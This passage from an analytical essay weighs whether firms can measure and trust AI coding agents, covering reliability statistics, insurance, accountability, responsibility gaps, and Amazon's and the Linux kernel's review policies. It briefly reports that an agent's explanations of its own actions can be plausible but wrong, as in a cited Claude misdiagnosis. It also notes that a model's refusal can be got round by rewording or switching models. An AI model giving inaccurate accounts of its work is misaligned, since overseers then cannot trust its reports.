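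Software firms also have no general reporting duty comparable to Waymo's. The federal order requires Waymo to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Some laws require software firms to disclose data breaches, but most faults never lead to a breach, and a count of breaches can't be converted to a rate unless the firm also discloses how many changes it made.

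Coding tasks are more varied than driving. Qameta's *We Will Be Driving Autonomously Long Before Any AI Provider Is Liable* argues that roads have a finite set of rules, while every software project has its own design and requirements. This understates how varied driving is, since rare situations missing from the training data have been the main obstacle for driverless cars, as Gavran notes. But the mix of trips in a city changes slowly, and Waymo can adjust for where its cars drive. A coding agent's mix of tasks changes whenever its users trust it with more, so a low fault rate on earlier routine jobs is a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones.

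Harm from code can also take a long time to appear, as it did with Microsoft's gateway fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A tester would almost never find one of these, but if a million machines run the program, such a fault will cause an error on one of them about every two days.

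Attackers are another problem, because they deliberately choose unusual inputs, and testers can predict a program's reliability only if their test cases are statistically similar to the inputs it will receive in use. No number of ordinary orders can rule out a fault in the shop's code that appears only when someone changes the order number in the web address. Customers might place ten million orders without doing that, leaving the shop with a spotless record, but an attacker might try it within minutes.

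### What makes code easier to test

A software firm can test an engineer and an agent under nearly the same conditions, whereas a Waymo and a human driver can't make the same trip through the same traffic. The firm can have the engineer and the agent build the same feature separately, run both versions on copies of the same orders and compare the results. It can also release each version to a random half of its customers. A firm willing to pay for the work twice can therefore ship both versions, which one objection to Ng's rule said was necessary to measure the difference properly.

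An agent can easily repeat a task many times, but the results show only how reliably it does that task. Trying a hundred different tasks once each gives a better estimate of its average performance across the firm's work.

Mistakes are also usually easier to contain in a software test than in a road test. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that there is "no click reboot or reload or refresh" for AI in the physical world. A software team can release code in stages and roll it back, so it can learn from more failures than would be acceptable if each one were a car crash. This advantage is much smaller for software that moves money or controls medical equipment, because the first failure may be irreversible.

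### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose an agent has made 300 changes without causing an incident. Its true incident rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how high it could plausibly be:

1. Let *p* be the chance that any one change causes an incident. If the changes are independent, the chance that *n* changes in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
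2. Find the value of *p* that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, the clean run would be even less likely.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of *n* independent trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 changes without an incident, the bound is about 1%. If the firm's engineers cause an incident in one change in 200, the agent's incident rate could still be twice theirs.

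The same rule shows what a staged release can catch. If a fault spoils one order in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 orders on the new version to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A shop with a million orders a day would reach that number in three days by giving the new version to 1% of its customers. But this works only for faults that ordinary orders can trigger. The Microsoft fault occurred only under particular loads, so more ordinary traffic might not have revealed it.

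Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

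Even then, the cars would have shown only that they were probably no deadlier than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% lower death rate would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% fall in reported injuries. Waymo has driven further than that, and its advantage on injuries is much larger than 20%, so its record is convincing on injuries but not on deaths.

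A firm that wants to compare an agent with its engineers needs two groups of changes. It also has to decide how much risk of a wrong answer to accept. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two incident rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about this many changes:

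7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for that significance level and power. Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300, changes per group. The last column of this table assumes a firm that makes 1,000 changes a month, split equally between the groups.

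| Incident rates to tell apart | Changes per group | Expected incidents in the two groups | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 | Under 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 | About 4 years |
| 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 24 and 47 | About 78 years |

In every row, the firm has to see about 70 incidents in total to detect a halving of the rate, so it needs more changes when incidents are rarer. A firm whose software already causes few incidents will therefore find it hardest to show that its agents do better. About 80 firms of this size could collect enough changes for the last row in a year by pooling their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as a change or an incident.

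A firm that knew its engineers' incident rate precisely would need less data. If it knew that they caused incidents in 2% of their changes, about 1,300 changes by the agent would be enough to detect a rate of 1%. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known, and acknowledged that this made their estimates optimistic. The assumption is less reasonable for a software firm, which has far fewer records and whose engineers keep changing how they work.

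### Related changes and chosen tasks

These sums are valid only if each change succeeds or fails independently, but changes often come in groups. If an agent misunderstands how the shop calculates tax, it may make the same mistake in all ten changes to the checkout page, and those ten failures would provide little more information than one.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of changes in a group and *r* measures how alike their results are. An *r* of 0 means the changes are independent, while an *r* of 1 means all the changes in a group succeed or fail together, so only the number of groups counts. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. If *r* is 0.05, the required sample rises from 2,300 changes to about 3,400 for groups of 10 and about 8,000 for groups of 50.

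A firm may not know how strongly its test results are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They include that doubt in the calculation and see how much it lowers their confidence in the software.

If managers give agents the easy jobs, the comparison will be misleading, and adding more changes will make the result more precise without correcting the bias. The firm could compare agents and engineers separately on each kind of work, but each comparison would need enough incidents of its own. Reliable answers for five kinds of work would take about 11,600 changes per group instead of 2,300.

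Random assignment solves this if people stick to it. Suppose engineers take over a fifth of the agent's tasks because those tasks look difficult, and the agent gets a fifth of the engineers' tasks in return. Even if the swapped tasks are typical, true rates of 1% and 2% will appear as 1.2% and 1.8%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 6,400 changes per group. If the tasks the engineers took really are more difficult, the comparison is also biased.

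### Proving that failures are very rare

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem long before coding agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

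Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives only one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than normal use. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make it short enough either. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

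Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀, then on their assumptions the chance that it will run without failure for a further time *t* is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure before there was an even chance of a billion more.

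Computers have become much faster since then, making enormous simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulation and to the method of deciding which answers are correct. This is a particular concern if the same agent writes the code and the tests. They also say that readers were wrong to treat their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit, because what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

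Human-written software faces the same limits. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's guidance, which relied on good practice and documentation and set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show convincingly that a program met one. Demanding that an agent prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate therefore means demanding something engineers couldn't prove about their own code before release. Engineers do, however, have decades of experience with their methods, which agents lack. The limit hardly matters for an online shop, where halving a 2% incident rate would be worthwhile and is quite possible to measure.

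### What happens when the model changes?

Evidence about an agent applies to the version that produced it. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 between June and November 2026. Suppose a firm always switches to the leading model, and a new one takes the lead every seven weeks. At 1,000 changes a month, each version would make about 1,600 changes before the firm replaced it. Even if none of them caused an incident, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the incident rate of about 0.19%, or one in 530. The firm could never show by this method that any single version did better than that. If a fault took three months to appear, the firm would already have replaced the version that wrote it.

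The firm could keep one version for the whole trial, but it might miss real improvements. Or it could combine the results of several versions, as Waymo does with its driving software. That would measure how well the firm's upgrade policy had worked, but one bad version could go unnoticed if the average was good.

Some evidence still applies after an upgrade. If the firm keeps the same tests, reviewers, access limits and monitoring, what it knows about them remains useful, though these safeguards may catch fewer faults if the new model makes different mistakes. The old model's record on similar tasks is also useful, especially if the developer changed little. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers in other fields build trust by improving one part of a trusted design at a time, so that they can test the new part and be fairly sure of the rest. They doubt that this works as well for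 software, where a repair can introduce a new fault. It is harder still with a new AI model, because training may alter its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to change.

A long run of good versions gives only limited assurance that the next one will be good. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that its next product will succeed at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), for an observer who starts with no opinion. If ten versions in a row met the firm's standard, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new version resembles the old ones.

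More recently, researchers have tried to calculate how strongly an old record supports confidence in a new system or setting. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the failure history of existing systems to judge a replacement that engineers believe is better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) covers claims such as "proven-in-use", which apply a good record to a new system or setting. Both papers use a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, which updates a person's initial beliefs as evidence arrives. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable starting point that fits those beliefs, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

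A short test of a new version can catch one that is far worse than the old one, but not one that is only twice as bad. In a simplified example, the old version caused an incident in one change in 10,000. The firm thinks there is an 85% chance that the new version is equally good and a 15% chance that it is worse. It then watches the new version make 300 changes, and none causes an incident. If a worse version would cause one incident in 100 changes, it had only a 5% chance of such a clean run, so the firm's confidence that the new version is equally good rises to 99%. If a worse version would cause one in 5,000, a clean run was likely either way, and the firm's confidence stays at about 85%.

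### Can anyone measure whose code is better?

Qameta thinks the attempt is hopeless. There is no benchmark, it argues, for "better code than a human in this specific context", so nobody can measure an AI system's superiority and no insurer can cover the risk. It is right that no single benchmark could cover every project. But a firm that wants to know whether an agent is better at its own work doesn't need one. It could run a trial:

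1. The firm picks one kind of work, such as changes to its order pages, and lists the tasks before anyone knows who will do them.
2. A computer randomly assigns each group of related tasks to an engineer, to an agent whose changes a person reviews, or to an agent whose changes merge once they pass the tests. The engineers may use their normal AI tools, since that is how they would otherwise do the work.
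3. The firm keeps the same version of the agent throughout, and all three groups go through the same tests and staged release.
4. People who don't know who wrote each change record any incidents over the following six months and judge how serious they are.
5. Security testers attack the code from all three groups, because ordinary use can't show how it stands up to an attacker.

The third group is there to show what happens when people stop reviewing. It would be reasonable to include it only where the firm can undo any likely harm.

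At 2,300 changes per group, the trial would take our firm about seven months, plus six more to watch for late incidents. By then the firm would probably want to use a newer model. It could count rollbacks in the first week for an earlier but less reliable answer, much as crashes that set off an airbag are used as a proxy for road deaths. So Qameta's objection is partly right in practice. A firm can measure a large difference in common incidents, but it will struggle to measure small differences or rare disasters before it changes models.

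The step from measurement to insurance is weaker. An insurer has to estimate how often clients will claim and for how much. It doesn't need to know whether an agent is better than an engineer, just as it can insure teenagers without believing that they drive better than adults. Qameta also says that losses from code are unlimited, but a policy can limit what the insurer pays.

A shared fault would be much harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the clients use the same model and fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. A trial at one firm can't show which case applies, so the insurer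 would also have to find out which models its clients use and how often their faults coincide.

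## What holds engineers to account, and what does a model lack?

Few firms have run such a trial on their engineers. They hire people after an interview or two and soon let them change software that handles other people's money. Opponents of delegation think this is reasonable because engineers are accountable for what they do, and wouldn't trust a coding agent in the same way even if it made fewer mistakes.

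Willison feels this difference even though he treats his agents' unread code much like another team's. As an engineering manager, he trusted a team that had built good software to do so again, because bad work would hurt its reputation. His agent also has a good record, but it has no reputation to lose. Another difference, which he doesn't mention, is that somebody on the other team had probably read the code he skipped, whereas nobody has read his agent's code if he hasn't.

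This reply to the "better than human" argument is strongest for risks that measurement doesn't capture, such as rare failures and inventive attackers. An engineer who knows she will have to answer for the result has a reason to think about those risks even though no test covers them. If harm still occurs, the people harmed can turn to someone who can explain it, apologise and put it right.

### The slide and the responsible individual

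Opponents of delegation often quote a training slide that IBM supposedly used in 1979, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) traces the image to a Twitter post of 17 February 2017. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), the person who posted it had found the page among their father's work papers and later lost it in a flood. An IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but the date depends on one person's word, and nothing suggests that its rule was ever company policy.

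The slide's conclusion is also narrower than people tend to assume. Deciding to release code that nobody has read is a management decision, but writing a function isn't. A firm could follow the slide exactly and still let agents write all its code, as long as a person made the decision to release it and answered for that decision.

Some firms already work roughly this way. GitLab's *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a page in the software company's staff handbook, credits Apple with the idea of naming one person who is ultimately responsible for each project. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, argues that an agent should never have that role, because machines, unlike people, can't take accountability for their actions. Linear, which makes software for tracking engineering tasks, has built the same rule into its product. Users can assign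 a task only to a person, who may delegate it to an agent but stays accountable for the result, according to Linear's *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*.

This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but that person may not be able to answer, since an engineer can be the named owner of a hundred changes without having read any of them.

### What accountability does

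Accountability does several jobs at once, and a model is much worse placed to do some of them than others:

| Function | How it works for an engineer | What a model has |
|---|---|---|
| Known author | Her name is on the change | A substitute: the firm can record the model version and the person who delegated the task |
| Explanation | Colleagues can ask what she intended | Part of it: logs show what the agent did, but its stated reasons may be wrong |
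| Fear of consequences | She could lose a promotion or her job | None that anyone knows how to create; the firms behind the model can have it |
| Reputation | Good work earns trust, and bad work loses it | A record, but no personal stake in it |
| Learning from error | She remembers the incident and takes more care | A substitute: new tests, written instructions or retraining |
| Freedom to refuse | She can object, warn others or resign | Part of it: a model can refuse, but people can get round the refusal |
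| Compensation | Her employer usually pays | None of its own; the firm that used it can pay |
| Recognition of the harm | She can admit her part and apologise | None that would mean much; people at the firm can give it |

Of the things that hold engineers to account, a known author is the easiest to replace when a model writes the code, as long as somebody keeps the records. *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a blog post that grew out of a conversation with Claude, asks who is accountable for 44,000 lines of agent-written code that no person has looked at. If the agents belong to a firm, the firm can name someone accountable before the agents start work. Accountability is harder to assign when nobody knows who runs an agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that AI agents could create a large amount of economic activity for which no entity is responsible.

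Getting a reliable explanation from an agent is harder. It can describe its code fluently, and its log of commands is often more complete than an engineer's memory. But when someone asks why it did something, it writes new text, which may not describe what caused the mistake. Claude's plausible but wrong diagnosis of the crashing duplicate-code tool shows how convincing such text can be. Engineers also misremember and make excuses, but investigators can ask them what they knew at the time and check their answers with colleagues who were there.

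Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who writes about software reliability, treats consequences as the most important part of accountability. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an AI system accountable because nobody can punish it. It can't pay a fine or go to prison, and the worst anyone can do is unplug it. Training arguably does something similar to punishment, since developers give failed attempts low scores and the model becomes less likely to repeat them, but it penalises only the failures that developers can detect. If a shop's customer loses money because of a fault in code written two years earlier, that loss will probably never affect a model's training.

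Reputation is both evidence of good work and an incentive to do it. A model can supply the evidence, and its developer has the incentive, because customers will leave if its models write bad code. But the incentive is weaker for any single change, since one faulty refund button at one shop is unlikely to hurt Anthropic's business. Willison has also noticed that a project with a hundred recorded changes, clear documentation and thorough tests no longer suggests that its author worked hard on it, as it used to. He can now produce one in half an hour, and he can't tell from looking at it whether it is any good. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

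An engineer who causes an outage will probably remember it for years. An agent may start its next task with no memory of the last one, so somebody has to write the lesson down as a test or an instruction. One advantage is that every agent at the firm can follow a new instruction the same afternoon. But the agents get only the lesson that somebody thought to write down, while the engineer may also have become more careful in general.

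Refusal matters because a manager under pressure may want to release something unsafe. An engineer who refuses can cause delay and embarrassment, and if she resigns she may tell others why. Models sometimes refuse too, but a manager can reword the request or try a different model, and its developer can train the next version to be more compliant. Not all engineers use their freedom to refuse, and those with a mortgage and a demanding boss may feel they don't have it.

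### Preventing harm and answering for it

People value accountability both because it makes harm less likely and because it gives victims something they are entitled to. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) includes both among the purposes of blame. Blame discourages bad behaviour and reinforces shared standards, but it also expresses the feelings of people who have been wronged and helps to compensate them.

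Measured reliability can replace accountability as a way of preventing harm. Suppose engineers cause 20 incidents a year and an agent doing the same work causes 10 equally serious ones. The engineers' figure already reflects any extra care they took for fear of losing their jobs. Marking the agent down for lacking that fear would count the benefit of that care twice. This is the best answer to Ewerlöf's argument about punishment, but it works only for harms that the firm can measure. If neither the engineers nor the agent has caused a disaster so far, the firm can learn little from the comparison about which is more likely to cause one, and the engineers' reasons for taking care still count in their favour.

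A firm's obligations to its victims are a separate matter. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would be treating the family with contempt if he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer to the victims, even if they did nothing wrong. The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what precautions he took and assure the parents that he takes their child's rights seriously.

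Kiener's reason is that when someone fails to achieve the aim of a duty, it becomes a duty to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today, for example, should take them tomorrow. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, think that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident shows nothing about his judgement.

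If Kiener is right, halving incidents halves the number of people the firm owes an answer, but each person still affected has as strong a claim as before. This also helps explain why both Willison and Ewerlöf accept unread code in personal software. There is nobody else to answer to if a fault can hurt only the person who chose to run the code.

Someone other than the code's author can answer for a mistake. After Microsoft's November outage, customers heard from Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, and didn't need to hear from the author of the July fix. People at the online shop could likewise answer for an agent's mistake. Kiener adds that an answer can be short and needn't be technical. But it has to cover the precautions taken, and the shop is in a weaker position if nobody read the code. The lorry driver could say that he had checked his brakes and was watching the road. If the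 shop can say only that the agent usually gets things right, its customers may reasonably think it was careless. It would have a better answer if it had tested the agent on similar work and released the change in stages.

Ewerlöf goes further, arguing that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. That is too strong as a general rule, since an airline's chief executive is responsible for engines she couldn't repair. But somebody at the airline can repair them, or knows who can. If no one at a firm understands its code, the firm may be unable to fix a fault, even if it apologises for it.

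### Do engineers really answer for their code?

Defenders of delegation can object that this overstates how accountable software engineers are. An engineer whose mistake costs a customer a week's trade will rarely face a legal claim, because customers claim against the firm. Software licences also commonly disclaim responsibility, and open-source code typically comes "as is", without any warranty, though courts may not always uphold such terms.

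The reply is that legal liability was never the main thing keeping engineers careful. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) found that engineers are held accountable by formal measures such as performance reviews, but also by their colleagues' expectations and their own wish to do good work. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), accountability among engineers who reviewed one another's code worked like a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they still felt responsible, but to their own professional standards rather than to their colleagues.

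Both studies rely heavily on what engineers say about themselves, so they can't show how many faults this sense of duty prevents. They do suggest that delegating work to AI agents could weaken that sense in the engineers who remain, since an engineer whose code is written by one agent and reviewed by another has fewer colleagues to let down.

Blameless reviews are a more serious problem for the reply. After an incident, many software firms ask everyone involved to describe what they saw, believed and did, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. The group then works out which weaknesses let the mistake cause harm and agrees on how to fix them. The practice draws on aviation and medicine, where people who feared punishment tended to hide information investigators needed. If firms that care a great deal about reliability have given up punishment, a model's immunity to it can't be much of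 a defect.

This counts heavily against Ewerlöf's version of the argument, but a blameless review removes only the punishment. Engineers still have to attend, give an honest account and carry out the repairs, and their colleagues will remember how they behaved. The review also depends on people who can say that an alarm was confusing or that they felt rushed. An agent's log may be a more accurate record of the sequence of events than an engineer's memory, but it isn't a trustworthy account of why a bad choice seemed sensible.

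The last objection is that reputation is a poor guide. Willison's trust in another team rested on his memory of a few projects and perhaps on how much he liked the people. A firm can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a job applicant. The objection holds for common, reversible faults, because good measurements are better evidence than reputation. It is weaker when a new version has replaced the one the firm tested. Engineers can change too, but they don't usually change that much in a few months.

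### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers discussed a more general form of this problem long before coding agents existed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that it is fair to blame people only for what they can foresee and control, and that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that some of the harm they cause will be nobody's fault.

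Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps. All four can arise with AI-written code:

- Culpability: nobody deserves the blame. A fault gets through because of an unclear request, an odd choice by the agent and a gap in the tests, and everyone involved has a fair excuse.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own work to one another. An engineer can't tell a colleague why the refund code works as it does.
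- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. A welfare office stops someone's payments, and the contractor that supplied the software can't or won't explain why.
- Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or courage to do it. An engineer treats security as the agent's business.

The gaps need different remedies. Naming a responsible person for each project may help with active responsibility, but it won't help that person explain code they have never read. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations had these gaps before they used AI. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, it can be hard to blame any of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

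Matthias's argument fits a machine that keeps learning while people use it better than it fits AI-written code. The agent that writes the shop's refund code may be unpredictable, but the finished code is ordinary text that stays the same until someone changes it, and an engineer could read it before release. If she doesn't, she has chosen not to know what it does, and her ignorance is usually a poor excuse. She has a better excuse if the firm gives her more code than anyone could read, but then the firm made the choice. An agent with direct access to a live database is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because its actions can take effect before anyone sees them. On a related point, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that problems of knowledge need to be separated from problems of control.

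Other philosophers deny that there is a troubling responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates one. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some accidents, but compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge. They argue that if engineers made the risk as low as feasible and didn't impose it unfairly on particular people, the lack of a culprit is not a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what reasonable care requires. Bridge builders have accepted standards for it, but people are still arguing about what the standards should be for AI. The standards are especially unsettled for unread code, which some engineers consider negligent to release and others release every day.

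Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In one of his examples, a driverless car speeds up because its software wrongly classifies a brief gap in the fog as clear air, and then skids because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither cause alone would have led to the crash. He holds that the software's designer and the owner must both answer for it, and that neither can use the other as an excuse, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. By this reasoning, the engineer who delegated the task, the manager who dropped code review and perhaps the model's developer would all be answerable to the shop's customer.

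When a customer has five people to ask, each may refer the customer to somebody else. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. It recommends that at least one human entity be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in who is held accountable, but the recommendation is sensible. Kiener's theory and the fear of a gap lead to much the same advice, that a firm should decide who will answer for harm before anything goes wrong.

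### How skipping the check becomes normal

A named person who is accountable for code can still gradually stop checking it. Willison worries that this is happening to him, and calls it the "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for organisations that relax a safety rule, see no harm result and begin to treat the lower standard as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

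*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Five months later, Willison recognised the pattern in his own work, where each success he hadn't checked made it easier to skip the next check.

A programmer who has watched an agent make 100 changes without a serious mistake may feel that he knows it well. Those successes are evidence of reliability, but weaker than they feel, because by the rule of three the agent's rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%.

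Reading less also makes an agent's record look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 500 changes, ten of them have faults, and a programmer who reads a faulty change spots the fault half the time. He will find about five faults if he reads every change, but only about one if he reads a fifth of them. That 80% drop seems to justify reading even less, though the agent hasn't improved. Ewerlöf's impression is that the people around him who don't read an agent's output are more confident in it.

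A firm can reasonably relax a check if it decides in advance which changes to stop reading, has evidence for that decision and keeps reading a random sample. Willison's case is harder to judge because he relaxed his standard without deciding to. He began with simple jobs that he was confident an agent would get right, and nothing warns a developer when the next job is slightly harder.

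## Can review and testing replace what the model lacks?

A firm can try to make up for what a coding agent lacks by having a person approve each change and take responsibility for it, or by running automatic checks that it considers strict enough that nobody needs to read the code. Amazon and the Linux project have leaned towards human approval, while the security company StrongDM has banned human review.

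### Amazon's disputed rule

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site broke down for about six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to the Financial Times. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology, used part of a regular weekly meeting to discuss them.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes an internal briefing for that meeting. The briefing identified a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the failures spread widely, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also said safeguards for new uses of AI were not yet fully established. From then on, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI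 help, in addition to Amazon's ordinary code review.

Amazon denies most of this. In a statement on its website, it says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements are false. It also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

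The documents reporters obtained are hard to reconcile with a simple denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, but neither side's account establishes that.

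In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role. More usefully, it also says that its systems let one engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have. A senior engineer reviewing the change might not have known that the wiki was out of date, but a limit on how far a single change could spread would have helped whether the bad advice came from an AI tool or a colleague.

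### The Linux kernel's signature

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Contributors send changes, called patches, to maintainers who each look after part of the code. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding this line, the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement, that they have the right to submit the code.

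The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. An agent that looks for bugs should try to reproduce any non-trivial bug before reporting it, and must never send anything to the maintainers itself. The document explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

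According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the policy grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and shipped with Linux 7.0. It originally also required contributors to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" tag that named the agent and the model version. By August 2026, the documentation called for only the word "LLM" (large language model).

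The tag lasted less than a year. In July the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed removing it because many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in a reply on the kernel's mailing list that other kernel guidelines still asked for disclosure. Maintainers agreed to drop the tag on 8 October. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the latest development cycle had the tag. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

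Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that what matters is whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading maintainer, had wanted to keep the AI disclosure tag but changed his mind. By early November, the documentation no longer included the tag.

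The maintainers may not have considered that dropping the tag would deprive researchers of data. The kernel's public history records which changes later needed fixing, so with an honest tag on every patch, researchers could have compared the fault rates of AI-assisted and unassisted changes. But most users of AI leave the tag off, which makes it useless for that comparison, so perhaps little was lost in practice.

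The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to state which tools they used and for which parts, and tells them not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. Maintainers can reject such patches without a detailed review. This puts most of the work on the person who chose to use the agent and saves maintainers time.

### How much can one person check?

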